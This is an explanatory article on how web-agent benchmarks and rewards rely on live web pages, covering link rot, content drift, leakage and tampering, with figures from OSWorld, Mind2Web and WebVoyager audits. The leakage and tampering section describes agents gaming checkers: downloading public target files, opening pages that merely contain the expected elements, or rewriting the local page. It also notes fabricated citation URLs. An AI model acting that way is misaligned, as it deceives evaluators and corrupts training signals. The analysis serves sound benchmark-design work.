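# Changing and tampered ground truth in tests and rewards for web agents

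## How a web agent's answer is checked

A web agent is a computer program that carries out tasks on websites on a person's behalf, such as comparing prices, filling in forms or looking up facts. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, takes in what the browser shows and chooses what to click or type next. To measure how often an agent succeeds, developers give it tasks and compare the result with an answer or end state that they treat as correct, called the ground truth. For web tasks, the ground truth often comes from a page, file or data feed that somebody else controls. These sources can disappear, change or reveal the answer to the agent, and people who gain from the result can alter them. How badly this distorts a check depends on where and when the check gets its ground truth.

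### Agents, benchmarks, checkers and rewards

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives an instruction and an observation of the screen, which can be a screenshot, a text outline of the buttons and fields, or both. It returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The action changes the computer's state, and the agent gets a new observation. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the paper's experiments).

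A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The OSWorld benchmark has 369 tasks, all on an ordinary Linux desktop and some in a web browser. Each task comes with an instruction for the agent, steps for setting up the starting state, and a script that checks the end state. The main score is the success rate, roughly the share of tasks the agent completes.

The checker is whatever marks the agent's work. In OSWorld it is a program with two parts. One fetches the relevant part of the end state, such as a saved file or the text in a window, and the other compares it with what the task's author expected. A checker can also be a language model. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built one that lists a task's key requirements, selects the relevant screenshots and judges whether the agent succeeded. It agreed with human judges about 85% of the time.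 At least two people labelled every run and a third settled disagreements, which is careful but slow. Programs are fast and consistent, though Xue and colleagues note that strict rules are sensitive to changes in a website.

Developers also use checkers to train agents. They let an agent attempt many tasks and reinforce the behaviour that scores well. The numerical score that the checker returns is then called a reward. In OSWorld it ranges from 0 to 1, with 1 for success and a fraction for partial success. The agent also gets credit for correctly recognising that a task is impossible. *OpenComputer* (2026), a more recent set of desktop tasks, reports two figures for the same test runs. The success rate counts only tasks on which the agent meets every requirement, while the average reward is the mean share of checks passed. An agent that passes three of the four checks on a task therefore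 gets a reward of 0.75 but adds nothing to the success rate. A wrong verdict in a test misleads people about the agent, while one in training reinforces the wrong behaviour.

Good checkers take a lot of work to build. The OSWorld team spent about two hours per task on writing and examining the evaluation alone, and over 400 more hours on four rounds of checks. Even so, fifteen months after release, the benchmark's maintainers at the University of Hong Kong had collected about 300 reported problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) concludes that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined."

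### Where the ground truth lives

The simplest way to check an agent's answer is to compare it with one that the task's author stored when writing the task. AssistantBench, a set of information-seeking tasks on live websites, scores an agent by how much the words of its answer overlap with the stored answer. As Xue and colleagues point out, this restricts the benchmark to questions whose answers do not change over time, which rules out testing whether an agent can find today's price.

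A checker can instead read a live page or data feed when it scores an answer. In one task in OSWorld's documentation, the agent must save an open blog post as a PDF without margins. The checker then makes its own PDF from the same web address and compares the two. Xie and colleagues give another example, the number of citations of someone's paper, which a script looks up after the agent has finished. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, found that about a tenth of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data.

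Some checkers rely on the pages that agents cite. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose their own products, travel plans and sources, then fetches the cited pages and tests whether they support the agents' claims.

Finally, the tester can host the site. *WebArena Verified* runs its websites in containers, which are sealed software packages that a tester can start on their own machine. Its checker inspects the site's internal state after any task that is supposed to change something.

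A single benchmark may mix these arrangements, and even a stored answer has to be hosted somewhere. OSWorld's reference files used to be on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked downloads for everyone whenever too many people fetched them. According to XLANG Lab, this disrupted evaluations, and the team moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

### The cheapest hotel in New York

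One OSWorld task, which Epoch AI singles out as "particularly brittle", tells the agent to find the lowest-priced hotel in New York City for two adults next weekend. The agent works on TripAdvisor, a travel site, and the checker looks for particular elements on the page where the agent ends up. It locates each one by its absolute XPath, which is the full route to the element from the top of the page's code, such as the second block of the page, then the third block inside that, then the first line of text. If TripAdvisor inserts a banner above the second block, the route no longer leads to the same element.

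The task belongs to the older generation of the benchmark, whose project page, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, announced a successor, OSWorld 2.0, in June 2026. The task is still a useful example because its verdict is meaningful only if many things go right. The task's author could not have stored the name of the winning hotel, since the dates of "next weekend" keep changing. Instead, the author wrote down in advance which elements the finished page should contain, and the rest of the ground truth is on TripAdvisor's live site.

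Three things are easily confused here. The first is the fact itself, that a particular room in New York is the cheapest for two adults on those nights. The second is what the source, TripAdvisor's listing, shows about that fact. The third is what the checker reads, which is only the content of a few elements at fixed positions on the page.

Time complicates matters further. The author wrote the task on one date, the agent acts on another, and the checker scores the result later still, whether by seconds or by months. If the question is whether the agent got it right when it acted, a sound verdict needs this chain to hold:

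*what the checker reads at scoring = what the source shows at scoring = what the source showed when the agent acted = the fact when the agent acted*

The date of writing comes in at the left-hand end. The rules for reading the page date from then, and they must still pick out the content that the author meant. (The chain is sufficient for a right verdict, though not strictly necessary, since two errors can cancel out.)

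The main risk in checking an answer depends on where the ground truth is kept. If the tester stores the correct answer in advance, the main risk is that the fact changes after the answer is written and before the agent acts. Scoring doesn't use the live source, so it can happen a year later without affecting the result. If the answer is checked against cited pages, the main risks are that a page changes between the agent's visit and scoring, or that it was wrong to begin with. If the tester hosts the site, the site's own state is the ground truth, because the task refers to nothing outside it. Only the agent changes that state if the tester has set the site up well, but the checker can still misread it.

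The hotel task can go wrong at every one of these equals signs.

A test that asks for the cheapest hotel may check the agent's answer against TripAdvisor, but TripAdvisor may not list a small guesthouse that takes bookings only by phone, or it may show a rate before fees. An agent that sorts the listing by price would then pass even though the traveller overpays. An agent that found the guesthouse's own website would do the better job but fail, because the test expects a TripAdvisor page. A tester can avoid this problem by narrowing the task to "the cheapest hotel on TripAdvisor". The listing is then right by definition, but the task is slightly different from what the traveller wanted.

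The correct answer can change between the agent's actions and the scoring. OSWorld's script runs once the agent has finished, so the interval is short, but rooms sell and prices change all the time. Relative dates can also cause errors. If the checker works out "next weekend" from the clock at scoring, an agent that starts late on Sunday evening and finishes after midnight could search for one weekend and be scored against another. XLANG Lab had to repair how OSWorld's checkers calculated relative dates, and it lengthened the booking windows of some other tasks from four months to more than eight.

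The link between the page and the checker's reading of it is the weakest. If TripAdvisor redesigns its pages, the old XPaths no longer find anything and every agent fails, including one that did everything the traveller asked. Epoch AI judges that such an update would make the task unsolvable. A website may also block automated visitors. XLANG Lab lists, among other problems, pages that block suspected robots, puzzles that test whether a visitor is human, and trouble reaching TripAdvisor through a proxy, an intermediary server that hides where a request comes from.

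In repairing OSWorld, XLANG Lab replaced some checks on page structure with checks on the URL, which on many sites records the search settings. A URL is probably more stable than the position of a block on the page, but the site's owner can change it too. XLANG Lab's list of problems includes an Apple product-comparison page whose URL format changed. The lab also labeled tasks by how likely their environment is to change, reserving "high" for sites that often alter their layout or content.

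When a check requires an exact match, as in the hotel task, most accidents count against the agent, because a page can fail to match in many ways but will rarely match by luck. So neglect alone will probably lower scores more often than it raises them.

Some wrong verdicts come from mistakes in writing the task rather than from changing sources. In an OSWorld task about hiring a car at Boston's airport, the instruction gives only the dates, but the checker requires noon for both pick-up and return. In another, the stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. Epoch AI found serious errors of various kinds in about 10% of the tasks. A task author's mistake needs correcting only once, whereas a check that depends on TripAdvisor can break again when the site changes.

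### Disappearance, change, leakage and tampering

**Disappearance** means that the checker or the agent can no longer reach the source. If TripAdvisor took down its New York hotel pages, their addresses would stop working, which is known as link rot. The developers of Aime Browser-USE, a web agent, found a real case in WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. One task required the agent to question a chatbot on a Hugging Face page that no longer existed. Blocking bots has much the same effect on a check, although human visitors can still see the page.

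**Change**, also called content drift, means that the address still works but the page shows something different, such as a new price on the hotel listing or a new layout. When the check relies on a stored answer, a change in the world or on the page can make that answer stale, meaning that it was once correct but no longer is. (The 24.93 above is not stale if it was wrong from the start, as Epoch AI's sum suggests.) Change can be hard to distinguish from disappearance. Aime Browser-USE's developers also report a task that depends on the "Market Data" section of the BBC News website, which a redesign removed, although the site still loads. It makes sense to classify such a failure as a change if the address still leads to a page.

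**Leakage** occurs when the agent can read the answer, or later information that gives it away, during the test. The result can then be misleading even if every step of the check works. OSWorld's task files are public and its test machines have internet access. Epoch AI observes that a model could in principle find the files online and download the target state, though it knows of no case where one did. On the hotel task, an agent could look up which elements the checker looks for and open a page that contains them without comparing any prices. The page might even be the right one, but the pass wouldn't show that the agent can find hotels. Later information can leak the answer when a tester asks an agent to predict hotel prices for a month that is already over, because the agent can look them up.

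**Tampering** is a deliberate change to a source, or to its record, made to alter the outcome of a check. A hotel that cuts its rate to fill empty rooms is making an ordinary change to its listing, but it would be tampering if it posted a rate it will never honour because it knows that a company trains shopping agents on that listing. The agent could also tamper. Xie and colleagues' checkers for browser tasks connect to the browser on the agent's own machine, so an agent might produce the required elements by rewriting the page in that browser, without changing TripAdvisor's real site.

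Suppose the pass rate on the hotel task jumps or collapses overnight. If the page shows an error message instead of the listing, the listing has probably disappeared. To detect a change, the tester has to compare today's page with an earlier copy. Tampering would look like any other change in that comparison, so the tester would still have to find out who edited the listing and why. Neither check would reveal leakage. Any evidence of it would be in the log of what the agent opened.

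## How fast web pages vanish and change

Web tasks, like footnotes that cite web pages, go out of date when the pages they rely on change or disappear. For more than two decades, researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly by following the links in published articles and court opinions.

### Why a changed page is harder to spot than a missing one

Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues point out in *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016) that readers can at least recognize link rot, because they get an error message. With content drift, they may never notice that the page has changed.

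A program can usually detect link rot in a single visit. Web servers send a three-digit status code with every reply, such as 404 for "not found" or 200 for success. If a whole site has gone, the program gets no reply, often because the site's name is no longer in the domain name system, the internet's directory of site names. Content drift produces no such signal, because the server sends a 200 and an ordinary page, as it would if nothing had changed.

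Status codes can miss even link rot, because some servers answer a request for a missing page with code 200 and an apology or the site's homepage. This is known as a soft 404. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested addresses made of random characters from about 1,500 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that replied sent a 200. Zhang also fetched 7,293 real pages with a program that doesn't run scripts. About a fifth of the replies with code 200 lacked the page's main content. Many were empty frames whose text loads only in a full browser, and others were bot checks or error pages.

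These replies bias both measurements. A soft 404 that counts as a live page hides link rot, while a bot check looks like drastic content drift to anyone who compares it with an old copy of the page. Zhang tested this on the cited sources in ExpertQA, a collection of claims that experts have verified. Apparent drift was 21.9% when every 200 counted as content, but only 5.8% after Zhang removed the unusable replies. (A language model did the sorting, and a closer review of a sample suggests that it flagged somewhat too many pages.)

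### How many pages disappear

The best-known recent estimate of link rot comes from *When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study by Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024). They sampled just under a million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies large parts of the web, taking about 90,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023. When they checked the pages in October 2023, a quarter were gone. The loss was 38% for pages from 2013 and 8% for pages from 2023, but it did not fall steadily in between. Age is not the only factor, since 26% of the 2017 pages were missing compared with 32% of the 2019 pages.

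The team used each year's March/April crawl where it could, so the 2023 pages were only about half a year old and the 8% is not an annual rate. The estimate is also deliberately conservative. The team counted a page as missing only if its domain was gone or the server returned one of nine error codes. It counted soft 404s as accessible and did not look for content drift.

Chapekis and colleagues also followed links from existing pages. They found at least one dead link on 21% of government pages, 23% of news pages and 54% of Wikipedia pages, where they checked only the references. Of the individual links, 6%, 5% and 11% were dead, respectively. The team followed only a tenth of the links on government pages and half of those on news pages, so the true share of pages with a dead link is probably higher for both.

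*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (Garg, Alam and colleagues, 2024) found much lower survival rates than Pew did. Of its 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, only 35% still worked in 2023. The figure was about 40% for addresses first archived between 2012 and 2021, whereas Pew could still reach 62% to 78% of its pages from each year between 2013 and 2021. Part of the gap may come from the definition, because Garg and colleagues counted every refusal and timeout as a dead page. But they also counted any redirect that ended on a working page as alive, even if that page was unrelated to the original, which would raise their figure.

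Garg and colleagues also found that, among addresses that no longer worked, homepages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and the pages beneath them 1.3 years. These medians exclude pages that still worked, so they understate how long a typical page lasts. But the difference matters for web tasks, because their answers are usually on the deeper pages. University websites also turn over quickly. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (Paris, Paris and Baumann, 2026) compared 15 crawls of German university sites and estimated that about 27% of the addresses are replaced each year, a half-life of roughly 2.2 years.

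Some of the missing pages survive as copies. The Internet Archive later looked up 5.4 million addresses from Pew's data in the Wayback Machine. Its *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reports that 26% of the addresses were dead, including 16% that had an archived copy. The archive therefore held copies of about six in ten dead pages, and only about a tenth of all the pages were dead with no copy there. (The post's opening summary says that roughly 15% of the dead pages were rescued, but that figure is a share of all pages.) The share was lower for older pages, at 38% of the dead pages from 2013. The rates for recent years are inflated because the archive had imported data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample. The Internet Archive also relied on status codes and did not check what the copies contained.

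When an AI agent cites a dead link, the model may have made up the address, rather than cited a real page that has since gone offline (link rot). *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates the two cases and reports that 10.1% of the addresses cited by OpenAI's deep research agent failed, about a third of which had never existed. A checker that attributes every dead citation to link rot would fail to penalize the made-up ones.

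### How many pages change

Estimates of content drift vary even more than those of link rot, mainly because researchers disagree about what counts as a change.

*Perma* (Zittrain, Albert and Lessig, 2014) examined all 555 links in US Supreme Court opinions from 1996 onwards. Status codes showed that 202 links were broken. Research assistants then opened the other 353 and compared each page with the footnote that cited it. Another 76 no longer led to the cited material, so about half of all the links had failed. Only five of those 76 led to updated pages. Most were redirects or disguised error pages, which the paper describes as link rot in disguise.

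The same paper probably overstates the problem in law journals when it reports that more than 70% of their links no longer lead to the cited material. The team sampled enough links of each status code to study each code separately, so links that returned errors made up too large a share of the sample. Fewer than four in ten of the sampled *Harvard Law Review* links had returned a 200, against 67% of all the journal's links. Readers found the cited material on 68% of the pages that returned a 200. Multiplying 67% by 68% suggests that about 46% of the journal's links still worked and a little over half had failed.

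Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain found that a quarter of the links to specific pages in *New York Times* articles were dead (*What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, CJR, 2021). Reviewers then read 4,500 pages that still loaded and marked a page as drifted if it no longer contained the information that the article had referred to. Overall, 13% of the pages had drifted, and the share was 4% for articles from 2019 and 25% for articles from 2009. One link from 2008 led to a New York City Council member's page and now leads to the page of whoever currently represents the district.

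Jones and colleagues used a computer to compare the text of web pages cited in scientific articles. To establish what each page contained when it was cited, they searched 19 web archives for the last copy before the article's publication and the first copy after it. They accepted a copy as faithful only if the two copies got the maximum score on all four of their measures of text similarity. (An earlier study of the same links, Klein and colleagues' *Scholarly Context Not Found* (2014), accepted any copy from within 14 days of publication.) About 30% of roughly 1.06 million links passed the similarity test. In August 2015, they compared these copies with the live pages. Around a fifth of the pages had gone, and 76% of the 241,091 they could compare had changed.

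The gap between 13% and 76% is largely due to differing definitions. Jones and colleagues count any difference the measures detect as drift, presumably including a new menu item. By that strict rule, only about a quarter of the pages cited in 2012 were unchanged three years later. If an average similarity score above 80 out of 100 is close enough, the figure rises to between 60% and 70%. But text can score high and still differ in meaning. In the paper's example, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" score 91.8.

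A tester with a stored answer needs to know whether the relevant information is still on the page, so the newspaper reviewers' question is the more useful one. A checker that looks for elements at fixed positions, as in the hotel task, is sensitive to much smaller changes. Jones and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Adar and colleagues of how long individual elements of web pages last. The median survival rate was 95% after a week, 63% after five weeks and 11% after a year.

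### Official figures that change after release

Sometimes only a number on a page changes. Statistical offices often publish first estimates of figures such as quarterly economic growth before all the data have arrived, then revise them. Zittrain and colleagues describe how the Corporation for Public Broadcasting updated the number of stations on its website without dating the change, so the page no longer matched a Supreme Court opinion that had cited it.

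Text comparison is poor at catching small changes that alter a task's answer. Suppose an office revises a growth figure from 0.3% to 0.5% on a long page. Two of Jones and colleagues' four measures depend only on which characters occur in a text, so their scores would still be perfect if 3 and 5 both appear elsewhere on the page. The average of the four measures would hardly change, even though the number the task asks for is different.

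The correct answer then depends on whether the task is about the office's first announcement, for which 0.3% is still right, or the best current estimate, for which it is out of date. The question "What was growth in the second quarter?" leaves this open, so an agent could fail for reporting what the office's page now shows. The task's author can avoid this by naming the release that the answer should come from.

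### Tasks that need several pages

Many tasks require an agent to visit more than one page. If a task uses five pages, and each independently has a 92% chance of surviving until the test, the chance that all five survive is 0.92⁵, or about 66%. The same calculation with Pew's results shows how quickly the odds fall for older pages.

| Year of the pages | Still reachable in autumn 2023 | Chance that five independent pages all survive |
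|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 92% | 66% |
| 2022 | 85% | 44% |
| 2021 | 78% | 29% |
| 2013 | 62% | 9% |

The calculation assumes that the task needs all five pages, that each has the same chance of surviving, and that losing one doesn't affect the others' chances. The last assumption is wrong for pages on the same site. Of the 25% of pages that Pew found missing, 9 percentage points came from domains that had stopped working. Five pages on five unrelated sites have a 24% chance of all surviving (0.75⁵). If they share a site, the site has a 91% chance of surviving, and each page on a surviving site has a chance of about 82.4% (0.75/0.91). The chance that all five survive is then about 35% (0.91 × 0.824⁵).

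Even 35% is probably too low, because pages on a working site also tend to disappear together. When the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia moved its website in 2001, all the old links to its documents led to the new homepage. Archives can also lose many pages at once. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (Macgregor and Davidson, 2026) found that more than a fifth of Europe's research repositories were dead, along with about 19,000 locations that scholarly works had cited or used.

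Correlation therefore helps a single task whose pages are all on one site, but it also means a benchmark can lose many tasks at once. If a benchmark spreads its tasks evenly over 15 websites, as WebVoyager roughly does, one redesign could break about 7% of its tasks.

### Applying these figures to a benchmark

A benchmark designer can safely conclude that some pages will be gone within months, that deeper pages are at more risk than homepages, and that a status code of 200 is weak evidence that a page is still usable. The studies are much less useful for predicting how many tasks will break, because they sampled different kinds of pages from those used in web tasks. Pew sampled ordinary pages from across the web, and the citation studies sampled pages that lawyers, scientists or journalists had cited. Designers of web tasks tend to choose big commercial sites, which seldom vanish but constantly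 change their prices and layouts. Such sites may also be harder for a program to read. In Zhang's data, 26% of the responses with status code 200 from the ten thousand most popular sites were unusable, compared with 16% for the least popular group.

None of the studies measured whether the answer to a question had changed. A page can be completely rewritten and still give the same opening hours, or change by one digit and make a stored answer wrong. To find out how fast their tasks expire, designers have to recheck the tasks directly.

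## How outdated answers distort benchmark scores

Several research teams have rechecked benchmark tasks on the live web months or years after people wrote them. The share of tasks that failed these checks ranged from about a tenth to more than half, partly because the teams counted different things as failures.

### How many tasks still work

Much of the evidence concerns Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. For each task, it stores copies of the pages and a reference path, the sequence of actions a person took to complete the task.

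In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried to redo 780 of the tasks on the live sites about a year after the benchmark's release. Of these, 96 (12%) had expired completely because the sites had changed. They dropped another 142, mainly because the instructions were ambiguous or the essential steps were hard to define. The 12% is probably too low for web tasks in general, because the team had already left out every task with a time-sensitive description, such as a specific date.

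In 2025, Xue and colleagues checked 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference paths. An invalid task is one that nobody can complete any more, for example because the site has removed a feature. A task with an outdated path may still be doable with different clicks. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) blur this difference by citing the finding as evidence that nearly half of the tasks became outdated within two years. The jump from 12% to 47% therefore doesn't show that tasks expire faster as they age.

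*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators audited all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found more than 75 with fixed dates, such as a hotel search for January 2024. Many of those dates have passed, so agents can't do the tasks as written. Skyvern, a company that develops a web agent, gives a different kind of example, a task that asks the agent to find out on apple.com when the Apple Vision Pro headset will be released. The headset was already out by 2025.

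Many questions in GAIA, a set of 466 questions for general AI assistants, specify a date, such as one about ice cream standards "as reported by Wikipedia in 2020". Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) say the questions have been robust to changes on the web in practice, but they expect some decay and suggest replacing broken questions every year. No audit seems to have tested this robustness. Users of the benchmark's Hugging Face page have disputed several stored answers, but those answers may have been wrong from the start rather than become outdated.

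Benchmarks that rely on live data feeds seem to break even faster. ToolBench tests whether a language model can use thousands of online services through their APIs, the interfaces that let one program request data from another. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, sent test calls to these APIs and found that only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the other calls failed because the API was unavailable, and some failed because they were not authorised. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) also cites frequent interface changes as a common reason why tools in such benchmarks stop working.

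Guo and colleagues reran four of ToolBench's published setups, and all four scored lower than in the original paper. Dead APIs may have contributed to the drop, but so may ToolBench's checker, a language model whose verdicts were unstable. The team therefore ran a more controlled experiment with a better checker. They made 10%, 20% or 50% of the working tools return a failure message, and scores fell considerably.

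### What it took to repair OSWorld

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points.

That loss looks like an upper bound. The 13 broken tasks are 28% of the 46 in the Chrome section, so the loss is that large only if the agent would have passed nearly all of them. XLANG Lab reports that UI-TARS scores 40% on the whole repaired benchmark. If it would have passed 40% of the broken tasks, the loss would be about 11 points in the Chrome section and between 1 and 2 points on the full benchmark.

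XLANG Lab published its repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Besides redesigned pages, changed URLs and bot checks, it had to deal with several other kinds of web change:

- Speedtest.net had removed the button for exporting results as a spreadsheet file, which one task required.
- NBA.com refused connections from some regions, and connections to Steam, a games store, timed out.
- Some places that agents were supposed to book were no longer available.

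For some repairs, the lab changed only the checker, updating the code that reads pages and allowing approximate matches between URLs. Other repairs changed the task itself, for example by sending the agent to a different ticket seller (Ticketek instead of SeatGeek) or by choosing a different place to book.

The whole revision took about ten people roughly two months. If they all worked full time, that is about 400 working days for some 300 problems, or more than a day each. (Many of the problems had nothing to do with the web, so the cost of the web repairs alone is unclear.)

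Pan and colleagues reduced the human work of maintaining their tasks by automating part of it. They recorded a working sequence of actions for each task, and their software replays these from time to time and reports the steps that fail. A person then repairs the task, which takes about half as much human work as annotating it did. They had to fix 18 of the 542 tasks in three months, or about 13% a year if the rate is steady. This is close to the 12% that had expired in their original sample.

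### What a stale answer does to a score

Suppose that a share *q* of a benchmark's stored answers is stale. Let *p* be an agent's success rate on the tasks whose stored answers are still correct, and *m* the probability that it gives the outdated answer on a stale task. Its expected score is then:

*observed score = (1 − q)p + qm*

When a task's stored answer is out of date, the checker rewards the old answer and rejects the current one. An agent that reads today's page will usually fail, while one that answers from memory may pass, because the model's training data may date from the same period as the stored answer.

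Let *q* be 0.12, borrowing Pan and colleagues' figure for expired tasks as an illustration. One agent reads the web well, with *p* = 0.90 and *m* = 0.05. Another relies on memory, with *p* = 0.85 and *m* = 0.60. Their scores are:

*reads the web: 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.798*

*relies on memory: 0.88 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.60 = 0.820*

The worse agent scores about two points higher. Its true success rate is also below 85%, because it gives the old answer to 60% of the stale tasks and can be right on at most the other 40%. Its overall rate is therefore at most 79.6%, compared with 90% for the agent that reads the web, assuming that agent reads changed pages as accurately as the others. The agent that reads the web is thus at least ten points better.

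| Share of stale answers | Score of the agent that reads the web | Score of the agent that relies on memory | True success of the agent that relies on memory, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 5% | 85.8% | 83.8% | 82.8% |
| 12% | 79.8% | 82.0% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 73.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |

The ranking reverses once the stale share *q* passes about 8.3%. In general, the better agent scores lower than its rival when *q*/(1 − *q*) is greater than the better agent's lead in *p* divided by the rival's lead in *m*. Here those leads are 0.05 and 0.55.

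How realistic this is depends mostly on *m*, which none of the audits measured. A value of 0.60 is probably high for an agent that has a browser and is told to use it, but models answer some web tasks from memory. Akkil and colleagues judge that about 15% of WebVoyager's tasks have answers that a model probably already knows or can find with a simple search, such as the world record for the men's 100 metres. Mialon and colleagues found that GPT-4 without web access could answer some questions that people had browsed the web to answer, mostly because it had memorised pieces of the answer.

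*m* also depends on the model's training date. An older model's training data is more likely to reflect the facts as they were when the task was written, so stale answers may favour old models over new ones.

### Does every agent suffer equally?

If two agents have the same *m*, stale tasks shrink the gap between their scores but don't change their ranking. The stale tasks add the same amount to both scores, and the gap is (1 − *q*) times the gap in *p*, so a lead of 5 points shrinks to 4.4 when *q* is 0.12. In this case, the common argument that stale tasks don't matter much for comparisons, because every agent faces the same ones, is sound.

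The defence is strongest for tasks that no agent can pass. When a page has disappeared or a checker looks for an element that no longer exists, *m* is zero for every agent, so the maximum score drops but the ranking stays the same. Tool benchmarks provide some evidence of this. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) rescored ToolBench's recorded runs with a stricter checker and got much lower scores, yet the models ranked as before, even though many tools had failed in those runs.

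There is less reason to expect model rankings to hold when answers are stale, because there is no reason to expect stale answers to affect a model with a good memory and one that checks every page equally. The closest example of a reversal comes from Pan and colleagues, who ran 40 tasks both on Mind2Web's stored pages and on the live web. MindAct, a model trained on Mind2Web, completed 10% of the tasks on the stored pages, against 5% for GPT-4 and 2.5% for GPT-3.5. On the live web it completed 7.5%, while both GPT models completed 10%.

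That difference on the live web amounts to a single task. The reversal is clearer in partial progress, where MindAct completed 26% of the required steps on the live web and GPT-4 completed 41%. However, the scoring rules also differed. On the stored pages, an agent had to predict the recorded action at each step, which penalises other valid routes and favours a model trained on similar recordings. The experiment therefore shows that an old snapshot can rank agents differently from the live web, but not how much of the difference is due to the snapshot's age.

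The defence also depends on everyone running the same tasks at the same time. An agent with the first set of values above would score 90% at a benchmark's release and 79.8% once 12% of the answers were stale, without getting any worse. Developers also often decide for themselves which tasks to leave out. According to Akkil and colleagues, some WebVoyager results cover all 643 tasks, while others exclude 3, 8 or 55, and the results for Google's Project Mariner and OpenAI's Operator exclude an unknown number.

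These exclusions are large enough to change a ranking. Zunic, a co-founder of the agent developer Browser Use, reports a success rate of 89.1% on 586 tasks. Skyvern reports 85.85% on 635. If every excluded task counted as a failure, Browser Use would drop to about 81.2% and Skyvern to about 84.8%, so Skyvern would lead. Counting them all as failures is too harsh, because some were impossible, but Akkil and colleagues say that many of the tasks Browser Use excluded were only difficult.

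Changing the tasks can also bias the results. Skyvern changed one task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier. Agent-E's developers moved the dates in their tasks forward by eight months. Even this kind of update can make a difference, because an agent that has to click through a calendar month by month needs more steps to reach a distant date.

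The choice of which tasks to exclude matters more as agents approach a perfect score. A leaderboard run by Steel.dev lists an agent using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that passed 610 of 615 WebVoyager tasks, after its developers excluded four as currently impossible. Counting those four as failed would raise its number of failures from five to nine.

### Asking only questions whose answers do not change

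The simplest way to avoid stale answers is to choose questions whose answers don't change, as AssistantBench does. Naming a date or a version of a page, as GAIA does, makes many more questions usable. In a WebVoyager task about finding locksmiths in Texas City, Akkil and colleagues similarly replaced "open now" with a fixed time, 10 a.m. The answer no longer depends on when the test is run, though a locksmith can still change its opening hours.

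This narrows what the benchmark measures. It leaves out questions about today's prices and, as Xue and colleagues point out, tasks with no answer to report, such as filling in a form. An agent could score well on it and still be bad at noticing that a page has changed since its model was trained.

Answers that don't change also have more time to get into training data. The designer reduces *q*, but may end up with questions that a model can answer without opening a browser. Mialon and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking questions that combine several sources, so that the answer was unlikely to appear anywhere as plain text. They still list training data contamination as one of two ways GAIA may decay. The other is that the evidence disappears from the web, which a date in the question doesn't prevent.

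For booking tasks, Akkil and colleagues use a placeholder such as "20 days from now", which a script turns into a real date just before the test. This keeps the task possible and its difficulty fairly constant, but nobody can store the right hotel in advance. They recommend that people judge the results using written criteria for each task. Their annotators agreed 95.9% of the time, but this method requires human work for every run, whereas reusing a stored answer requires almost none.

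### Repairs make old and new scores hard to compare

Repairing a task keeps it useful but changes the test. Suppose the maintainers of the benchmark in the example above correct all the stale answers. The agent that reads the web goes from 79.8% to 90%, while the one that relies on memory drops from 82% to at most 79.6%, even though neither agent has changed. The new scores are more accurate, but comparing them with last year's would make the web-reading agent appear to have improved by about ten points.

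Epoch AI found that OSWorld's maintainers had changed a further 10% of the task instructions after the July 2025 revision, and considers such updates highly unusual for a benchmark that isn't meant to be live. It argues that fixing tasks that were impossible or needlessly hard makes models look as if they had improved. Many people still call the revised benchmark "OSWorld", so a reader may not know which version a score comes from.

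XLANG Lab tried to limit the damage by repairing checkers rather than instructions wherever it could. Repairing a checker keeps the agent's task the same but changes the score, since the new checker passes work that the old one would have failed. Epoch AI says, however, that the July release changed most of the instructions.

Without official repairs, a benchmark still changes, because it splits into many private versions. XLANG Lab describes how people who found errors had little reason to report them and instead ran their own altered versions of the tasks, sometimes to get higher scores. An official repair at least gives everybody the same new test, provided that it has a version number and the maintainers rerun the older agents. XLANG Lab reran a number of agents on OSWorld-Verified, but this isn't always possible because, as Mialon and colleagues point out, companies change or withdraw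 the models behind their products.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that when a task becomes impossible, the maintainers should remove it from the benchmark and recalculate all earlier success rates without it. This requires no new runs, only the old results for each task, which Skyvern published but many developers did not. A fair comparison between two dates should include only tasks that were possible on both.

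Removing expired tasks shrinks the benchmark and leaves a growing share of tasks from websites that rarely change. Xue and colleagues plan to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty. They sort tasks into three levels by the number of steps a person needs, and count any task with 11 or more steps as hard. Two tasks at the same level can therefore differ a lot in difficulty, so replacing many tasks could change the average score even if the agents stayed the same.

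## Tampering with the page a check relies on

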